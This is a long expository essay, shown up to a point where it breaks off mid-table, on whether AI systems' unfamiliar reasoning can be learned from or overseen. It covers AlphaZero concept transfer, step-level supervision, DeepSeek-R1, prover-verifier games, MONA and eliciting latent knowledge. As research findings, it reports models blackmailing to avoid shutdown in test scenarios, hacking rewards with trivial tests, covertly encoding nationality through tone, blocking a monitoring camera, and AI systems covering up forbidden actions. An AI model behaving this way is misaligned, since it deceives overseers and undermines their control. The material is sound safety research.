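A generative network can redraw an ECG because an ECG is a drawing, but strategy in a game is harder to depict. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

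They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with a worse one. They looked for a list of numbers *v* that told the two apart:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations in the preferred and the worse line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, makes most entries zero. Suppose the preferred line has activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the worse line has (1, 1) and then (2, 3). Then *v* = (1, 0) works, because 3 > 1 and 4 > 2. A list of zeros would also satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides.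 For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

The researchers chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, close in strength, disagreed about the best move. Ideas that distinguish those versions are likely to be advanced. The researchers then filtered the candidate ideas in two ways.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by teachability. For each concept, they collected example positions and chose as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Control students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

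The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activation from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it more accurately than the grandmasters' patterns did, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

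The novelty test compares games, which isn't quite the same as comparing knowledge. Grandmasters might understand a plan but avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game against a human. Schut and colleagues note that people play to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, while AlphaZero plays for the best move.

One surviving concept shows that a plan can be unfamiliar even when every move in it is visible. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the squares around Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it seems to waste time. It lets White give up the queen, the strongest piece, for a long-term advantage. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. The researchers had trouble describing what this puzzle has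 in common with the concept's other examples.

So the researchers taught the grandmasters by example. The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

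| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small, and the first grandmaster accounts for 5 of the 11 extra correct answers. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. If the teaching had no effect and each score that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 8 of the 10 would rise about 5% of the time. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with 8 rises, 3 ties and 2 falls give at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The larger error makes the gain less certain, though still suggestive.

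The grandmaster experiment also had no control group. Some student networks trained on random positions, which showed how much any good teaching would help, but no grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero games before the final test. The researchers acknowledge that the first puzzles may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. They think this is less likely with grandmasters, who look for unusual ideas professionally, and they call the study a proof of concept.

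Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may have learned to predict AlphaZero's moves without learning to judge them, because they were given its choices as the right answers. A person taught this way by a model that relied on a shortcut could learn the shortcut. Stronger play eventually exposes a bad idea in chess, and patients' later health can expose one in cardiology.

### When nobody can translate the signal

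People will still be unable to learn some signals. Schut and colleagues searched only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, and a plan may depend on several concepts at once or on one with a more complicated form. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, but they may also have discarded or rearranged human concepts once the network had used them to choose a move, so the drop doesn't measure new knowledge.

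In medical images, the evidence may be invisible even when researchers know it is there. A network could still identify patients' race from heavily filtered X-rays, for example. A person can learn to see a slur at the end of a wave, but those X-rays may have no comparable feature to point out.

People can still test an untranslated signal by checking its predictions at other hospitals, as Obermeyer's team did before looking for the slur. They can also limit how they act on it. Obermeyer suggested using the ECG score only to decide who should have further tests, and told Scientific American that "you don't have to believe the AI at all." A false alarm would then lead to an ultrasound instead of surgery. A reassuring score is more dangerous, because a doctor might cancel a test that the patient needs.

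But checking the pneumonia model's accuracy wouldn't have exposed its problem. The asthma rule would have predicted outcomes accurately at any hospital that sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and doctors caught it only because they could read it. Without a readable rule, the hospital would have needed a trial in which doctors followed the model's advice for some patients, with safeguards for those it recommended sending home.

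Tests of this kind need reliable records of what happened to people. HCPLive (2026) quotes Obermeyer as saying that data like the Swedish records are "incredibly hard to access". A hospital with such records can keep a useful signal that no doctor understands and monitor the results. Without them, it has no independent way to tell the signal from a shortcut, and restricting the model to evidence people can check may be worth the lost accuracy.

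## Human reasoning steps in the training of language models

Language models can write out their reasoning, so people can train them on reasoning steps instead of marking part of an input. A person writes the steps that lead from a question to its answer, or judges steps that a model has written. Unlike a mask, which limits the evidence a model uses, this training limits how the model gets from the evidence to an answer. It could therefore suppress a sound method that people wouldn't think of or wouldn't approve.

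The steps are also part of the model's output, and they may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Training could therefore improve the written reasoning without changing much else, as the third view predicts.

### One problem scored three ways

Suppose a hall has 19 rows of 21 seats, and 39 of the seats are broken. A textbook method for finding how many people can sit down might be to multiply 19 by 21 to get 399, then subtract 39 to get 360.

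The simplest way to train on this solution is imitation, which applies the usual loss with the textbook's text as the correct answer. If the model gives the first step a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.9, the loss is −ln(0.2 × 0.9) = 1.71, and training raises both probabilities. The first step's probability may have been low because the model gave another method more probability, but the loss is the same whether or not that method works.

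Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write its own solutions and rewards the good ones. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, while process supervision rewards each step. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) score a solution by the share of its steps that match a calculation in the human solution. A person can also judge each step on its merits. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the first major mistake in a solution, and counted every step from there on as wrong. Approval-based training extends step-by-step human judgment from reasoning to actions.

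| Model's solution | Final answer | Steps matching the textbook | Steps before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 × 21 = 399; 399 − 39 = 360 | Right | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 20² = 400; 1 + 39 = 40; 400 − 40 = 360 | Right | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 19 × 21 = 389; 389 − 29 = 360 | Right | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The solution with 20² is valid, because 19 × 21 is one less than 20². But it matches the textbook less closely than the solution at the bottom, which contains two mistakes that cancel out. Outcome supervision gives all three the same score. A judge who checks whether each step is correct can catch the mistakes, but will accept the unusual method only if they understand where 20² comes from.

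*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) includes a proof of when step rewards are safe. A model that maximises them is certain to get the best outcome only if no worse action earns as much step reward as the best one. Suppose the textbook method gives the right answer 90% of the time and the 20² method 95%, and their average step scores are 0.95 and 0.33. Palandye and colleagues combine the two kinds of reward as

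λ × step score + (1 − λ) × answer score

With these numbers, the 20² method gets a higher reward only when λ is below 0.05/0.67, or about 0.07. At higher weights, training favours the less accurate method because it looks more like the textbook.

### Early comparisons of steps and answers

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that language models were about equally accurate on school arithmetic problems whether they learned from final answers (23.5% wrong) or by imitating human solutions (22.3% wrong). The training method made more difference to the reasoning. When the best model trained on final answers alone got a problem right, it still had a mistake in its steps 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a model that also learned from people's judgements of each step. These figures are rough, since the 12.4% would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if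 one rater was enough.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to harder competition problems. They used these to train a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. It scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right, so three steps at 0.9 score 0.73. Choosing among many solutions to each test problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

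This is good evidence that human judgements of steps help a model recognise sound reasoning. But Lightman and colleagues didn't train the model that wrote the solutions, so they couldn't see whether such judgements would stop it from using unfamiliar methods. Their labellers could reject a step as "incorrect or unreasonable", and a method the labeller doesn't recognise might well seem unreasonable.

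In 2026, Palandye and colleagues did train the model that writes the solutions, a very small one with half a billion parameters. Rewarding steps that matched the human solution gave 63.7% accuracy on school arithmetic, compared with 53.8% for rewarding the answer. Rewarding a close match to human steps can evidently help a weak model, perhaps because the model learns little from a reward that only marks its answer wrong. But the step-trained model's solutions were less often logically well formed, contrary to the abstract's claim that step rewards make reasoning more valid. In a sample of 45 problems, 22% of its solutions were well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-trained model. A reward that gave steps 90% of the weight and the answer 10% did best on this measure, at 60%.

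Judgements of steps don't have to come from people. Uesato and colleagues found that reward models trained only on final answers agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the answer labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this kind of effect. A model checks each step of a solution, then predicts whether the final answer is right, and is rewarded only for that prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, a small model scored 85.2 out of 100 on a test of checking steps, higher than GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead bases its step labels on formal proofs that a computer can check. Neither method directly penalises a valid step for seeming strange to people.

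### Learning from answers alone

The best-known test of training without human reasoning examples came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it with reinforcement learning to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question, the model writes a group of solutions. A program checks the final answers or runs the code, and gives each solution a reward *r*. It also gives a reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Each solution then gets an advantage:

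*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Leaving the markers aside, if one of four solutions is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training makes the right solution more likely and the others less likely. Every step of the right solution gets the same credit, even if it was mistaken or unnecessary.

Guo and colleagues deliberately left out human examples. They argue that the solutions people write often omit important parts of reasoning, such as checking and reconsidering, so imitating them may keep a model from finding better strategies. They also avoided learned reward models, because a model may find ways to exploit them during long training. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the same trade-off. A reliable check of the final answer is hard to cheat but doesn't directly show which steps helped, while a model trained to judge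 steps gives more detail but can be biased.

Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the paper's first version). Taking the most common of 64 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The solutions grew much longer during training, and the model began to re-examine its work and try other approaches, though none of these changes was directly rewarded. In one solution, an intermediate version of the model broke off with "Wait, wait" and went back to the original equation.

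### Adding readable examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. The researchers describe gathering such examples by prompting models for detailed answers and collecting R1-Zero's more readable output, with human annotators refining the results. People therefore shaped the style of the reasoning, but models supplied much of its content.

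Several more stages followed, including reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, training on writing and other general tasks, and a final round that also rewarded helpfulness. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after readable examples | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
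| GPQA Diamond, science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

Guo and colleagues report that the examples improved both performance and readability. The final model is better than R1-Zero at programming and much better at following instructions. It scores only 1.9 points higher on AIME, and it scores 4.3 points lower on the science questions and 9.3 points lower on the Chinese olympiad.

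Those deficits might mean that readable reasoning limited the model, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell. R1 had extra data and extra rewards, and may have had a different amount of practice on mathematics. The low scores after the readable examples don't show that the examples did harm, either, because that version had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute its weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. To isolate the effect of the examples, they would need a model that went through all of R1's later stages without them.

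### Is there a human ceiling?

R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to solve difficult problems without imitating human solutions in its final stage of training. It doesn't show what a model could do without any human reasoning, because the base model had already been trained on a large amount of human mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this gave it extensive exposure to written reasoning. Some of the web pages it was trained on also contained answers by OpenAI's models.

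Reinforcement learning may mostly have made the base model's better habits more common. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites research from the same year which concluded that reinforcement learning alone doesn't expand a model's underlying ability to reason. If that was true of R1-Zero, human writing still limited the methods it could use. The tests can't settle this, because people already knew the answers to the problems. R1-Zero's unreadable passages aren't evidence of superhuman methods either, since they could just be badly written.

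A more controlled experiment compared people's reasoning with a model's as training material. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked volunteers who had competed in mathematics to solve 50 problems and document their thinking in great detail. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these solutions got 5.5% of 256 contest problems right. The same base model got 19.3% right when it was trained instead on a reasoning model's only slightly longer solutions to the same 50 problems.

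Du and colleagues revised the human solutions three times, adding failed attempts introduced by phrases such as "But wait...", working through special cases, and trying to present ideas in the order of discovery. Accuracy stayed between 3.9% and 5.0%. A model's solution shows more of the search for an answer than a human's does. The researchers observe that people usually write up a solution after they have found it, often giving a conclusion before the steps that support it.

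This supports DeepSeek's reason for leaving out human examples, but it doesn't involve evidence that people can't perceive. The volunteers also searched for the answer but left much of the search out of what they wrote, much as Carton and colleagues' annotators stopped marking text once they had enough to satisfy themselves. The reasoning model's text may also have been easier to imitate because it came from a model in the same family, Qwen, as the one being trained. The experiment used only 50 examples, so it is weak evidence of what a large collection of good human reasoning could do.

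### The cost of checkable solutions

An overseer must be able to follow a solution to judge it, and rewarding right answers can make solutions harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using a GPT-4-type model and school arithmetic. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its writing eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

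The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct when it acted as a "helpful prover", and for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct when it acted as a "sneaky prover". Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover's solutions were correct more often than the original model's, and people could judge them just as well.

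However, the model was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the figures at 60% and 80%. Some of this loss, known as the legibility tax, may come from giving up methods that a checker can't follow, but much of it may come from the training itself. One network played both roles, and its accuracy in the helpful role fell at the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened because the roles shared the same weights. The model also couldn't work through a problem before writing the solution to be checked.

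Kim and Lee first trained a solver for correct answers, then trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The solver was right on 57.0% of new problems and the translator on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' original. So solutions to school arithmetic problems can be made checkable with almost no loss of accuracy.

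But the translator only has to keep the solver's answer, and may reach it by different reasoning. This design follows the third view, because it changes the explanation and leaves the solver as it was. Different reasoning can be acceptable in mathematics, where a proof that holds up is good evidence whoever found it. Translation offers less for predictions like those of the heart-risk network, because there is no proof to translate them into. The researchers didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

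### When do written reasons tell a model anything new?

A written reason can help a model only if it gives something the model doesn't know and can't easily work out from the examples. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, built an artificial task to test this. Each input is a list of numbers, and the label depends on which of two numbers appears more often. The first two numbers in the list determine which pair to count. For example, the label for a list starting with 962 and 1 might depend on whether 80 or 40 appears more often. The explanation gives the numbers that matter for lists starting with 962.

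With 500 such rules and ten examples of each, a model without explanations got about 62% of new lists right. When it could look up explanations written for earlier examples, it got more than 98% right. With ten times as many examples but no explanations, it got only 87% right. But with just a few rules and many examples of each, the model worked out the rules and did as well as if it had been given them. Looking up explanations did not improve results on three existing collections of text with human explanations.

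Hase and Bansal also tried to use explanations to stop the model from relying on a shortcut. In the training data, a second pair of numbers always indicated the same label as the pair that mattered. Even when the input identified the right pair, accuracy on lists where the two could disagree was only about 75%, the score a model would get by answering yes if either pair indicated yes. The model hadn't learned to treat the identified pair as an instruction. This result concerns explanations supplied as extra input, so it isn't evidence against penalties on the features a model uses.

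Another option is to train a model to write its own reasons. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) did this with six models of up to 774 million parameters. In one task, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, then wrote a reason. The researchers picked out test questions on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer, such as treating the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction because the two often occur together in the training data.

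With 1,000 training examples, learning to write reasons raised the accuracy of one small model, BART-base, on these questions by 1.4 points. It lowered accuracy by 4.5 points with 10,000 examples and by 2.8 points with 100,000. The medium-sized GPT-2 gained 3.6 points with 1,000 examples and lost 1.4 with 50,000. Results varied between models, and larger models tended to benefit more. Most of the gains came when training data were scarce.

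Restricting a model to human evidence produced the same pattern in the earlier calculation with 1,000 irrelevant features, but the cause is probably different here. These questions penalise shortcuts, so a lower score suggests that the models relied more on shortcuts, not that they gave up valid evidence. The models also wrote the reason after the answer, so they could learn to produce good reasons without using them to choose the answer.

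### Teaching a model why

More recent evidence from training Claude, Anthropic's language model, favours teaching reasons. Anthropic had found that Claude sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios where wrongdoing would help it reach a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes.

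They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI did the right thing. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses to such scenarios with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses, the AI still did the right thing but explained more of the ethical reasoning. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, or to about 1% with roughly three times as much text.

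The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These were unlike the tests, since Claude itself had no decision to make, yet 3 million tokens of them produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate, broader check for misbehaviour. The improvement depended on the quality of the responses. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%.

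The result is good evidence that teaching reasons can help good conduct carry over to new situations, because a model that had only memorised right actions for familiar scenarios should have done worse in the broader check. Claude wrote the reasons under a constitution that Anthropic supplied, so they are a little different from the human rationales in other experiments. Rewriting may also have improved the responses in ways other than their reasoning.

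The risk of suppressing valid evidence is also smaller in this task than in medicine or mathematics. Anthropic decides what counts as good conduct for Claude, so its reasons define much of what the training aims for. In medicine, by contrast, a patient's heart can fail for reasons that no cardiologist has described.

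## Overseeing systems that know more than their overseers

Suppose a model finds a pattern that no doctor has described and, based on it, recommends treating a patient who looks healthy. An overseer who accepts only familiar reasons will reject the recommendation, along with every other good answer that depends on evidence people have missed. But an overseer who accepts any answer with a high score may encourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the score's designers wouldn't want.

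Whether to accept high-scoring plans that nobody understands depends partly on the stakes. If a good plan brings a gain of 1 and a plan that games the score causes a loss of 10, accepting every such plan is worthwhile only if more than 10 in 11 (91%) are good. If the loss is also 1, more than half is enough. But the overseer doesn't know what share are good and can't learn it from the scores, because both kinds of plan score well.

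Board games largely avoid this problem. The program AlphaGo, playing the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol, made a move now known as Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Nobody had to understand the move to trust the training that produced it, because the rules of Go, unlike most scores used in training, define success exactly.

### Rewarding only what the overseer foresees

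Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep an agent (a model that takes a series of actions) to plans that its overseer can follow. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by its own reward plus the rewards that come later. In state *s*, it favours the action *a* with the highest

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected total of later rewards

An early action can therefore earn credit for a payoff many steps later, even if nobody understands how it led there. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops the later rewards and favours the action with the highest

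*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues write that the agent will probably learn to influence the future only "in ways that make sense to the overseer", even if it could work out other ways.

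Unlike an explanation penalty, which may suppress unfamiliar evidence by accident, MONA deliberately excludes unfamiliar strategies. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on three artificial tasks, using the same rewards for both methods in each comparison.

In the coding task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned up to 1 point for valid, correct tests and up to 1 point for the share of those tests that its program passed. The reward did not require the tests to cover the whole problem. Suppose a varied set of tests earns 0.9 and the program passes 60% of them, while a trivial set also earns 0.9 and the program passes them all. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 for the varied tests and 1.9 for the trivial ones, so it favours the trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests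 themselves, which is 0.9 in both cases, so the model has no reason to make the tests easier.

The models behaved much as this calculation suggests. Those given ordinary training learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made the tests easy to pass. They earned more reward than the MONA models but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA had only removed the incentive to write bad tests. It hadn't taught its models to write thorough ones, since the approval ignored coverage. The researchers had also told the model in its instructions that it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected what it learned.

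The loan task shows how an agent can get around a ban on mentioning nationality. The agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality there. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the right decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time.

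With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although its summaries didn't mention it. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. When one Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the agent presented this as a good sign. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income and needed careful thought. Across many applications, changing the nationality greatly lowered the ordinary agent's score but not the MONA agent's, which was about as high as possible without using nationality. MONA prevented this signaling without requiring anyone to detect it.

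In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent still conveyed nationality through tone. So the penalty wasn't what made the agent use a code. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third task was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the task once it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, so an agent could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in, as long as this took fewer than 100 extra steps. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. Agents that took enough later steps into account learned to block the camera.

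The researchers also added random errors to the approval in this task. The agent then needed to look further ahead to do well, but even with large errors, at some planning distance it pushed in one box and left the camera alone. The researchers could recognise that distance because they already knew what blocking the camera looked like. An overseer who didn't know about the trick would have trouble choosing the right distance.

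### What the restriction buys and costs

MONA protects against plans whose early steps set up a later reward in a way the overseer hasn't understood. It doesn't stop an agent from cheating in a single step, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about an action, since the overseer's approval counts towards its reward. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps, if small enough, are usually easier to check than long plans.

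MONA prevents agents from learning good strategies as well as bad ones if the overseer can't see their value. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for MONA to produce Move 37. An agent could still become better than people at a task, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made themselves. How many good strategies are lost therefore depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Approving only the actions they would take themselves is very safe but rules out a lot. In the main experiments, the overseer approved any action whose usefulness they could see, which rules out less.

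Basing approval on results would rule out even less, but it undoes the protection. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and approval depended on how good that decision was. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to it.

This restriction matters for evidence that people miss, because they usually learn to trust such evidence from results. Cardiologists took the slurred wave in the electrocardiogram study seriously because it predicted later deaths. Under MONA, an agent couldn't learn a long treatment strategy from whether its patients survived. Overseers could still study those patients, work out why the strategy helped and approve it from then on. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could even come from whole research projects. The set of permitted strategies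 would then grow at the rate of people's understanding, which would be slower than the agent's.

MONA limits the sequences of actions a model learns, but not the evidence it uses for a single action. Predicting a death from an electrocardiogram takes one step, so there are no later rewards to remove, and MONA would leave the heart-risk network's training unchanged. A permitting mask, by contrast, could have suppressed that network's use of the slur. MONA would matter once a model used such predictions to plan months of tests and treatment.

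In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could still notice reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm. That is now less certain. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that AI systems have since attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. MONA might not have prevented these incidents, since it removes only one incentive for bad behaviour. The evidence for it also still comes from only three tasks, two with two steps each and one set on a grid, all designed to reward a particular kind of cheating.

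### When a model reports what people would believe

When overseers can't follow a plan, they could ask the model about it instead of avoiding it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why the answers might be unreliable. Its hypothetical example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating many machines. The system's predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage looks best to them.

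Many possible actions are too complicated for people to follow. Some might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. The predictor "knows" about the tampering in the sense that it must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict the footage correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report such facts.

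The obvious approach is to train an extra component, the reporter, to read the predictor's calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the approach relies on the reporter also answering honestly in situations they don't. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training.

The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "out of the country". The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and answers with that. The two give the same answer when people understand the situation. When the camera shows a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator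 answers that it is safe.

Training favours the simulator when the people who supply the answers make mistakes. If they are wrong about 10 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect simulator still matches every label, while a perfect translator's answers differ from 10 of them. More careful people would make fewer mistakes, but the simulator could learn to imitate them too. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of ways to improve the training data or favour honest reporters, and argue that each could fail.

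The problem could arise with the network in the knee study, which used evidence of pain that radiologists' scores left out. Suppose researchers added a reporter and trained it on radiologists' answers to the question "Is this knee damaged?" If a knee had damage that radiologists overlook, the reporter could answer "no" because a radiologist would, even though the network had detected the damage. Training on human rationales carries the same risk, because a model can match them perfectly by predicting the reasons people would give, even if it reached its answer another way.

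This argument doesn't show that real reporters will turn into human simulators. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure. They thought it quite possible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor has already done most of the computation, but they found no guarantee that it would.

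### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People may also be able to train a model to give better answers than their own, even when they can't label the hard cases reliably. Researchers study this with a small model that stands in for people and a larger one that stands in for the system that surpasses them. They train the small model on correct labels, use it to label new examples, some of them incorrectly, and train the large model on those labels. Burns and colleagues introduced this method, called weak-to-strong training, in 2023.

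The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

(accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose a small model is right 60% of the time, and a large model is right 70% of the time when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones. The large model has then recovered (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or half, of the gap. A negative value means the large model did worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early work showed large models tend to outperform the small ones that supervise them.

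Whether this can work depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of case, which the large model can already tell apart, and the supervisor mislabels 30% of the examples at random. Most labels for each kind are right, so a model that learns one answer for each kind can get everything right. If the supervisor instead mislabels every example of three kinds, the model learns the wrong answer for those three and scores 70%, the same as its supervisor. People who all overlook the same sign of disease make the second type of mistake.

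Unlike rationales, weak labels also specify only which answer the model should give, not which evidence it should use. The model can therefore rely on valid features that its supervisor can't detect, but it can also rely on shortcuts.

Jeon and colleagues tested what happens when the supervisor is unfamiliar with the material, like a radiologist reading scans from a new type of machine. Their supervisor was a small model that had learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs but had to label distorted ones. On 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion tested, a large model trained on these labels did worse than the small one. Systematic mistakes in the labels could explain why the large model did no better than its supervisor. But since it did worse, it must also have made mistakes of its own, perhaps because it copied the labels imperfectly.

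Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. Training starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, then alternates between adjusting the weights and the large model. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without any information about which one that was, and it beat other methods by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. But agreement is a good starting point only if the supervisors don't all make the same mistakes. For example, weighting people's opinions differently wouldn't correct the widespread belief that looking away is a sign of lying.

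### Four policies for unfamiliar reasons

An overseer can forbid reasons known to be bad, allow only reasons people recognise, translate unfamiliar reasons so people can judge them, or check the results and ignore the reasons.

| Policy | Valid evidence people miss | Shortcuts people miss | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid known bad reasons | Kept | Kept | Knowledge of each bad reason |
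| Permit only human reasons | Lost | Removed | Human reasons for right answers |
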